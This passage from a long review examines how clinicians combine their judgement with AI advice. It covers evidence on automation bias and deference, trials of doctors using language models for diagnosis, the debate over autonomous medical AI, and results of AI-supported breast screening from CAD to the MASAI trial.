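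|---|---|---|
| Reduced search | The clinician looks less carefully where the AI has marked nothing | The clinician's eyes never rest on the missed lesion, and the loss disappears if the clinician searches before seeing the AI's marks |
| Anchoring | The final judgement stays too close to the first opinion that the clinician saw or formed | The loss depends on whose opinion came first, and remains even if the clinician knows that the AI's opinion is worthless |
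| Deference | The clinician sees the evidence but assumes that the AI knows better | The loss shrinks when the same advice appears to come from a less trusted source |

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on search in *Automation bias in action*. They tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, who read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Their eyes also came to rest slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort". The breast radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking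 explained the mechanism.

That seems too strong. The readers' eyes came to rest about 6% less often, while sensitivity fell by almost half. The readers may well have looked at some of the cancers they missed and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, which would be deference. Settling this would take a record of whether each reader's eyes rested on each missed cancer, because the 6% figure is an average over the whole mammogram.

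The same readers did better on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. They may have been sceptical of the alarms, but deference to the AI could also explain the result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

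AI can also help by guiding radiologists' attention. In an earlier eye-tracking study, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI improved cancer detection and led radiologists to focus more on suspicious areas.

The skin-lesion experiment offers clearer evidence of deference. Everyone had already examined the picture and chosen a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so reduced search cannot explain why they gave up right answers. Anchoring should have kept them close to their own first diagnosis. They also switched more readily when they were unsure, changing 37.5% of their diagnoses compared with 14.7% when they were confident. (The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly each person answered.)

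Clinicians may defer to any apparent expert, human or machine. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in AI, but it doesn't separate deference from anchoring, because doctors might trust either source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, designed a test that better separates the two. They gave 372 Danish family doctors a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy, presented either as an AI's prediction or as the result of a familiar urine test, and recorded each doctor's decisions before and after seeing it.

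An AI's output can influence the same people in several ways. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising a reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason.

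### How one doctor can trust an AI both too much and too little

These experiments can be consistent with the finding that radiologists give an AI's evidence too little weight, because the same level of trust can produce both results. Suppose the doctor in the 1,000-case example settles every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin. She wrongly follows the AI in 40 of the 80 cases where only she is right, and wrongly rejects its answer in 75 of the 150 where only the AI is right. A planted-error experiment examines cases like the 80, so it finds overreliance. A comparison with the AI alone is affected more by the 150, so it finds that she rejects too much good advice.

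A perfectly rational doctor could show even more overreliance in a planted-error experiment. If she cannot tell in which disagreements she is right, her best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time, because the AI is right in 150 of the 230 disagreements. She then scores 850, which is better than she would do by tossing a coin, but she follows all of the AI's errors. A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't prove that a doctor reasons badly.

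The team's score depends on how much more often the doctor overrides the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. The three doctors below each override it in 115 of the 230 disagreements, so on average they trust it equally.

| Doctor | r | f | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates well | 0.90 | 0.29 | 72 | 43 | 879 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 | 75 | 815 |
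| Trusts herself in the wrong cases | 0.20 | 0.66 | 16 | 99 | 767 |

Persuading the coin-tossing doctor to trust the AI more lowers r and f together, so it can raise her score to 850 at most. Warning her about the AI's errors lowers her score. She can beat the AI only by learning to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists made errors both when the AI's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and correctly rated about 20% of the mammograms with wrong ones, so there is little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists departed from 18% of the right suggestions but correctly rated 46% of the mammograms with wrong ones.

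Suppose an AI's suggestions were right for 950 of 1,000 mammograms and the very experienced radiologists behaved in the same way. They would correct about 23 of its 50 errors and change about 168 of its right answers to wrong ones. Radiologists would probably follow such an accurate AI more closely. Even so, this experiment, known for showing overreliance, suggests that with a good AI, rejecting good advice could cause more errors than accepting bad advice.

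Studies that used real AI advice fit this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* cites six earlier studies in which endoscopists using AI performed worse than the AI alone. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, a 2025 skin-lesion AI raised 41 clinicians' accuracy from 69% to 80%, but the AI alone scored 81%.

Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses may help them tell good advice from bad. In the skin-lesion experiment, experts who were unsure of their first diagnosis gained 13.4 points from the AI, while confident experts gained nothing because they were usually right already. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. This suggestion is based on only 15 experts, and it would be risky for beginners, whose confidence may be less reliable.

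### Whether long use weakens the clinician

All these calculations treat the doctor's own ability as fixed, but it may decline as doctors get used to working with AI. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The study followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out growths during colonoscopy. It compared only examinations done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

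Sánchez objects that the examinations were not assigned at random, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could have lowered the detection rate. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* partly answers this by noting that the patients and procedures should have favoured a higher rate. Budzyń and colleagues also found a lower rate after adjusting for other factors. But once AI was in routine use, the examinations done without it may have differed in ways the records did not capture.

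Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have grown used to its prompts and paid less attention without them, rather than lost any skill. That habit could disappear after a few weeks. Researchers could check this by withdrawing the AI and retesting the same endoscopists later.

While the AI is switched on, it may more than make up for such a loss. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, a similar tool raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But to beat its AI, a team depends on the cases that only the doctor gets right. There are 80 of these in the 1,000-case example, where Team A, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3, scores 877 and the AI scores 850. If long use of the AI halved the 80 and changed nothing else, Team A would score 841, worse than the AI alone, even though its doctor would still choose between the two opinions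 just as well.

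## Trials of clinicians using language models

In most of the trials that also tested the language model alone, doctors who used the model did no better than it did. This was despite the fact that a language model's advice ought to be easier for a doctor to judge than that of earlier systems. A language model can read a whole case history, suggest several diagnoses and answer questions about each, while most of the AI systems in the experiments above gave a doctor a score, a label or marks on an image.

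### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. About half were still in training. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases, all based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

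For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points, while the findings for and against the three diagnoses were worth up to 12, so the score mainly measures how well doctors explained their reasoning.

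The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). Goh and colleagues also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%, and its estimated lead over doctors working without it was 16 points (95% interval 2 to 30). The doctors who had GPT-4 therefore gained only about an eighth of what they could have gained by submitting its answers.

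The scoring may explain part of the model's lead, because a language model readily writes out every finding for and against a diagnosis, while a doctor with limited time may leave out one that seems obvious. Goh and colleagues also designed the trial to detect a gain of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is compatible with anything from some harm to a large benefit.

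### Why the doctors fell short of the model

Goh and colleagues have chat transcripts for 22 of the 25 doctors who had access to GPT-4, and all 22 used it. The researchers suggest that the doctors wrote weaker prompts than the one used to test the model alone. For example, a doctor might have asked about one symptom instead of pasting in the whole case. Sánchez lists two other proposed explanations, that the doctors anchored on their first diagnosis and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez also points out that the trial tested none of the three explanations.

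If prompting were the main problem, doctors with more practice should have gained more. Doctors who already used such models at least monthly gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but both confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

A later trial in Pakistan gives better evidence. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use language models each worked on up to six written cases. Those with a model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. The model alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 percentage points (5.5 to 17.5).

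Even with training, these doctors scored below the model, but they gained about 70% of what they could have gained by copying it, compared with an eighth in the American trial. Better prompting may be one reason, but both groups had received the training, so the trial doesn't isolate its effect. Doctors who score 42.6% on their own also have more to gain from any competent adviser than doctors who score 74%.

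Better input also seems to help the model more than it helps the team. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a 2026 study by Schramm and colleagues in which a language model suggested diagnoses based on readers' written descriptions of a scan. The model was more accurate when a more experienced reader had written the description, but experienced readers gained less from its suggestions. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial that addressed the prompting problem by giving GPT-4 standing instructions on how to collaborate with a doctor. Whether the doctor or the model gives an opinion first may also matter.

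*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides direct evidence that doctors dismiss correct suggestions. In the study, 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. The table shows how the physicians responded when only they or only the model had been right at first.

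| Model's answer | Switched to the model when only it was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|
| No source judged to support it | 34% | 92% |
| At least one source judged to support it | 77% | 35% |

Without a convincing source, the physicians rejected two-thirds of the corrections they needed. With one, they accepted most corrections but also gave up most of their own right answers. In the terms of the 1,000-case example, r (the share of right answers they kept) fell from 0.92 to 0.35, and f (the share of needed corrections they rejected) fell from 0.66 to 0.23. The ratio of r to f hardly changed, going from 1.4 to 1.5, and stayed below the 1.875 that the team in that example had to exceed to beat the AI.

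Physicians were much more willing to follow the model when a source appeared to support its answer, but only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison was not randomised, so the wrong answers that came with an apparently supportive source may be unusually plausible mistakes, which would be harder to reject even without the source.

### Wrong advice to doctors trained in AI

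A trial from Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors were free to ignore the recommendations.

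Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed version. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed advice. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the averages understate the harm in the cases that did. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they were right in about 62% of the altered ones, so they resisted many of the planted errors, but the errors still lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points.

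The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but not enough. It compared doctors given flawed advice with doctors given sound advice, and had no group without advice. Doctors working without a model might have done even worse on the altered cases, especially if the rest of the model's reasoning about those cases was useful. The trial also did not report a score for ChatGPT-4o alone, so it cannot show whether either group outperformed its best member.

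### The average gain

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. Its 2026 update covers 42 studies and puts the gain at 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). This is about a third of the 0.64 average gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people using AI in many fields.

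The small average gain is consistent with the GPT-4 trial's result. Goh and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a gain of 0.22 standard deviations is 3.6 points, well within their interval of −4 to 8.

The meta-analysis compares doctors who had a model with doctors who did not, so it can show augmentation but not complementarity. Most of its studies are preprints or took place in simulated settings. *AI Consilium* (2026) warns of a substantial risk of publication bias in other 2026 meta-analyses of this question. If researchers are more likely to publish positive results, the true gain could be even smaller.

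The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model program certified in Europe for medical use, both alone and as an aid to physicians. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three conditions from written case reports. They gave a first answer and then consulted either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources.

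*AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that doctors’ accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual resources. Doctors using the program took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

Prof. Valmed alone scored 33.3%, the same as the doctors who used it. The researchers found that these doctors often relied on it too much and rarely too little, so many of them may have adopted its answer. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, even though only a third of their diagnoses were right. But the test had only three cases, so a program that always solved one and missed the other two would also score 33.3%, and a different selection of diseases could have given it a much higher or lower score.

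Some of the same researchers had earlier found complementarity. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students using a language model outperformed both the model alone and students using conventional resources. The students with the model spent longer on each case than those without it (505 seconds against 287), whereas the doctors in ALLIANCE spent less than half as long with the AI as without it. Perhaps the students examined the model's suggestions while the doctors mostly accepted them, but the trials differed in other ways too, and neither randomly varied how long people spent.

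*刚上班的年轻医生靠AI辅助，真的能少误诊吗？* ("Does AI really help new doctors make fewer misdiagnoses?"), a Chinese article that an AI wrote from public information (循证笔记, 2026), describes a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* by Zhou Hongyu's group at Tsinghua University. Fifteen general practitioners reviewed the diagnoses and explanations of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, for 150 cases of respiratory, circulatory and metabolic disease. The doctors' accuracy rose by about 20%, and the gain was almost the same for junior doctors and those with moderate experience.

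The article also reports that the model produced extra false positives and that junior doctors removed 43.6% of these on review, so the doctors did more than copy the model. But they may also have removed some correct diagnoses, and the article does not report the model's accuracy on its own. The result is good evidence of augmentation, but it does not show whether the doctors improved on the model's answers or made them worse.

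### AI alone in 2026

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer systems have a much larger lead over doctors on written cases. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The model matched or outperformed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, recommending tests and managing cases.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* in October 2026, starts with limited information about a patient and asks follow-up questions. Several AI agents discuss the case, much as a panel of doctors would (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of complex cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who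 could consult reference materials. The article cautions that this was a simulation and that the doctors were not a team of specialists, who might work together on such difficult cases.

A gap of that size leaves a doctor very little room to improve on the AI. Suppose that the two make their errors independently and that the team always chooses one of their two answers. Only the AI would be right in about 53% of cases, and only the doctor in about 6%. A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would reach 89%. If the doctor kept their own answer in every case where only they were right (r = 1), the team would still fall below the AI's 83% if the doctor rejected more than about 12% of the AI's good corrections. That threshold would be even lower if the two tended to fail on the same cases.

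### The case for removing the doctor

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla draw on results like these in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose their skills.

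Their most controversial claim is that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who is there to correct the AI's errors will probably make care worse. They write that it is "unsettling but seems probable" that AI alone will soon provide better care at the five tasks than doctors or doctor-controlled teams. According to epocrates, they expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030.

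The claim is well supported as a description of the average. Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better member, and in the two diagnostic trials that scored reasoning and also tested the model alone, doctors who used the model scored lower than it did. But the claim does not always hold, because the students in Roemer and colleagues' study outperformed their model. Almost all the evidence also comes from doctors who could overrule the AI on every case, so it doesn't show that care would suffer if doctors handled only certain cases, or only tasks that the AI cannot do.

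Some doctors accepted the essay's basic point. Prasad, a physician who writes about medical evidence, called it "absolutely possible" that AI alone would make many medical decisions better than a doctor using it. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already collected the relevant facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that the essay neglects what else doctors do for patients, and compares them to doormen, whose value to a building goes well beyond opening the door.

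Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in the same post, that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors often make fatal mistakes. They compare a doctor supervising an AI to a person driving a car with automatic safety features. By their figure, such cars would cause 70% more deaths than Waymo's driverless cars. The analogy works only if AI alone is already safer at the whole job, including gathering the facts, which Wachter questions.

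John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that some of the studies the essay cites are only simulations and that some contradict its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Wired*'s coverage. Emanuel answered that the essay is a forecast for four years ahead. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about weak models, but a simulation wouldn't be evidence about real patients even if it used a better model.

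In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution for a related reason, citing medicine's decades of experience with attempts to improve the quality of care. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA insisted on a central role for doctors in a framework it issued in August. Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that in October the AMA and five specialty societies objected that calling AI smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise. That objection concerns the profession's standing and doesn't help determine which arrangement makes fewer errors.

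### What written cases leave out

Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because human clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case. The researchers replaced giveaway medical terms with plain descriptions, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the diagnosis harder, but someone had still noticed the rash and decided to mention it.

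Written cases remove much of what a doctor could add to a team. A doctor at the bedside can notice a smell, a limp or a hesitation that never reaches the AI, and this kind of independent evidence makes complementarity possible. Trials with written cases therefore probably understate what the best teams could achieve, although they provide little information about whether ordinary doctors would use the extra evidence well.

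The dispute over the *JAMA* essay is largely about whether AI can collect the facts itself. Wachter points to an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which an AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it received the written case. He thinks patients usually don't know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One participant changed "the worst headache" of a patient's life to a "bad headache", and Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real sufferer would not have done so. Real patients can still leave out a symptom that seems irrelevant to them, so it matters a great deal whether the AI asks about it.

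Google's AMIE, a language model for medical conversations, appears to be good at questioning patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study in which AMIE and doctors interviewed actors playing patients, and expert physicians rated the interviews. The raters judged AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors, and for taking a medication history 68% of the time, against 45%. But an actor with a prepared role may describe an illness more clearly than a patient who is frightened or in pain.

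Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real online visits. In each, an AI interviewed the patient by chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who could see the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and decided on treatment. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors' decisions, so in this study the AI did better than the team, even though it had gathered the patients' information itself.

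Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. Most of the patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and the judges were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation. If the comparison covers only the cases in which the AI was confident, it shows that the AI could handle many simple visits alone, but a doctor would still have to handle the rest.

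Diagnosis scores are also a poor measure of skill in ordering tests. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) found that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Some of the extra tests might have found disease that the physicians would have missed. Others would have added expense and false alarms, which a score that counts only correct diagnoses does not penalize.

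Researchers have begun to test language models during care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and it found signs of overreliance there too. Kim (2026) reports in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that researchers tested a tool in Nairobi that checks the notes of clinicians at Penda Health. The clinician has normally seen the patient before this AI comments. An AI that works only from a clinician's notes still needs that clinician, so even scoring its answers separately would not show how well it would do alone with a patient.

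Treatment is often harder to score than diagnosis because several choices may be reasonable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided what to do in five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. Experts agreed on the scoring in advance. According to *AI Consilium*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but they did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Treatment decisions in these written cases therefore followed the same pattern as diagnosis.

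The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. The *JAMA* essay claims only that AI prescribes in line with guidelines, which is a narrower skill. Two patients with the same diagnosis may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and fewer side effects, and neither a guideline nor a written case can establish which a particular patient would prefer.

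## Breast screening with computer aid, from the 1990s to 2026

Doctors have used computer aid in breast screening since the late 1990s, and studies of it have covered more than a million women. Unlike written cases, screening mammograms come from real women, whose later health may reveal a missed cancer. Most of these studies compared radiologists with and without the computer's help, so they can show only augmentation, meaning that the team does better than radiologists alone. A few also scored the AI alone on the same women, which gives a better idea of what the radiologists add.

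### How screening works

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every one to three years. A radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. Screening found cancer in roughly four to eight of every 1,000 women in the studies below, so almost all the mammograms a radiologist reads are normal, and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

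Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus meeting settles doubtful cases. According to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play in reading mammograms*, a meta-analysis found that double reading detects about 10% more cancers than single reading. A second reader helps because one radiologist may catch a cancer that the other misses. In the programme covered by *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, one of the two radiologists had judged the mammogram normal in 23% of the cancers that screening found.

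Some cancers get past both readers. An interval cancer is one that comes to light after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Some interval cancers were invisible at screening, but Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite research in which 20% to 30% had already shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Programmes use interval cancers to estimate sensitivity:

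sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening in Germany found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### Computer marks and why readers dismissed them

The first computer aid was computer-aided detection (CAD), which the FDA approved for mammograms in 1998. A CAD program searched the image for clusters of tiny calcium deposits and for dense masses, and marked each suspicious spot. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then display the marks and recheck those spots. The marks did not include a diagnosis or a probability of cancer.

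To catch most cancers, the programs had to mark many harmless spots. Suppose that five of 1,000 women have cancer, and that CAD marks four of the five cancers and makes two false marks per woman, roughly as early programs did. The radiologist then sees 500 false marks for every marked cancer. If the radiologist would have found four of the five cancers without CAD, and CAD marks the missed one 80% of the time, CAD makes an average of 0.8 useful marks per 1,000 women. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about four useful marks and 10,000 false ones.

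Someone with that experience will reasonably expect the next mark to be false, and will sometimes dismiss a correct one. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers used CAD to look for lung nodules on chest X-rays and dismissed 32 of its 192 correct marks. Of those 32 marks, 25 were on nodules that were hard to see, so readers often rejected help where they most needed it. The readers dismissed as many correct marks in the second half of the study as in the first.

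### One trial in favour of CAD and two American studies against it

The best result for CAD came from the CADET II trial in England. Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms assessed both ways, so the two methods could be compared directly.

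Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers that screening detected, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and CAD, a difference of about 140 women among the 28,204 that NEJM Clinician reports for this comparison. The totals imply that both methods found 170 of the cancers, only the two readers found 29, and only the reader with CAD found 28.

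The trial didn't test a single reader without CAD, so it doesn't show how much CAD helped. If double reading usually finds 10% more cancers than single reading, a single reader would have found about 181, and CAD would have added about 17. But the readers in the trial may have been better than usual.

Results from ordinary American practice, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, were much less favourable. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven that introduced CAD during that time, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance.

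Lång and colleagues add that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% in Fenton's study, but detection of invasive cancers did not. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would. Finding them can therefore lead to overdiagnosis, which is diagnosing and perhaps treating a cancer that would never have caused harm.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it had lower sensitivity when they used it. By then, most American mammograms were read with CAD, so a great deal of money had been spent on software with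 no measurable benefit.

Some American results favoured CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) describes Gromet's comparison of single reading, single reading with CAD, and double reading at a large practice in North Carolina.

### Why the trial and American practice disagreed

CADET II compared one reader using CAD with two readers, while the American studies by Fenton and Lehman compared one reader using CAD with one reader not using it. CAD could match a second reader in England but fail to help a single reader in the US only if something else also differed.

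One likely difference is the readers' experience. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist points out that many American radiologists who read mammograms are not specialists and don't read large numbers of them. The same article describes a British study whose readers each read at least 5,000 a year. Someone who sees that many normal breasts may be better at telling CAD's false marks from real cancers, and so may recall fewer healthy women.

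The setting probably mattered too. Readers in a trial know that researchers will check their work, and are more likely to finish an unaided reading before turning on the marks. In a busy clinic, a radiologist may look at the marks early and search less carefully elsewhere, or begin to dismiss them after seeing thousands of false ones. The American studies were not randomised, so facilities and radiologists using CAD may also have differed from those not using it in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. None of these explanations has direct proof, although two experiments suggest that marks can change how people read.

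In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave the same 60 sets of mammograms to 20 readers with CAD output and 19 readers without it. Half the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen unusually many cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers, and the gap was largest for those that CAD had not marked correctly. Readers with CAD seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy. But the two groups were different people, and CAD missed a far smaller share of cancers in real use than in this sample.

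Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed an experiment with 50 readers that had found no significant average effect of CAD. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 easier cancers. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on 15 harder cancers. An average close to zero can therefore hide a small benefit for many readers and a large loss for a few. Six readers is a small sample, though, and sorting people by skill can exaggerate such a pattern, as Yu and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

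### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for newer AI comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. One group had standard double reading without AI. In the other, the AI program Transpara determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious findings.

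Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

1. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
2. The radiologists could see the score from the start.
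3. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the mammogram without the AI's marks and then turned the marks on.
4. For the top 1% of scores, labelled "extra-high risk", they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hiding the marks at first makes a radiologist search the whole image, which guards against the reduced search that CAD may have encouraged. Lång and colleagues, by contrast, showed the score early because they wanted it to influence the radiologists, making them slower to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was high. Researchers who run experiments with planted errors treat this tendency to be influenced as a danger.

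The table shows the main results. The interval cancer rates, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the other figures come from Hernström and colleagues.

| Result | Screening with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
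| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost no extra false alarms. CAD had never achieved similar results in routine practice.

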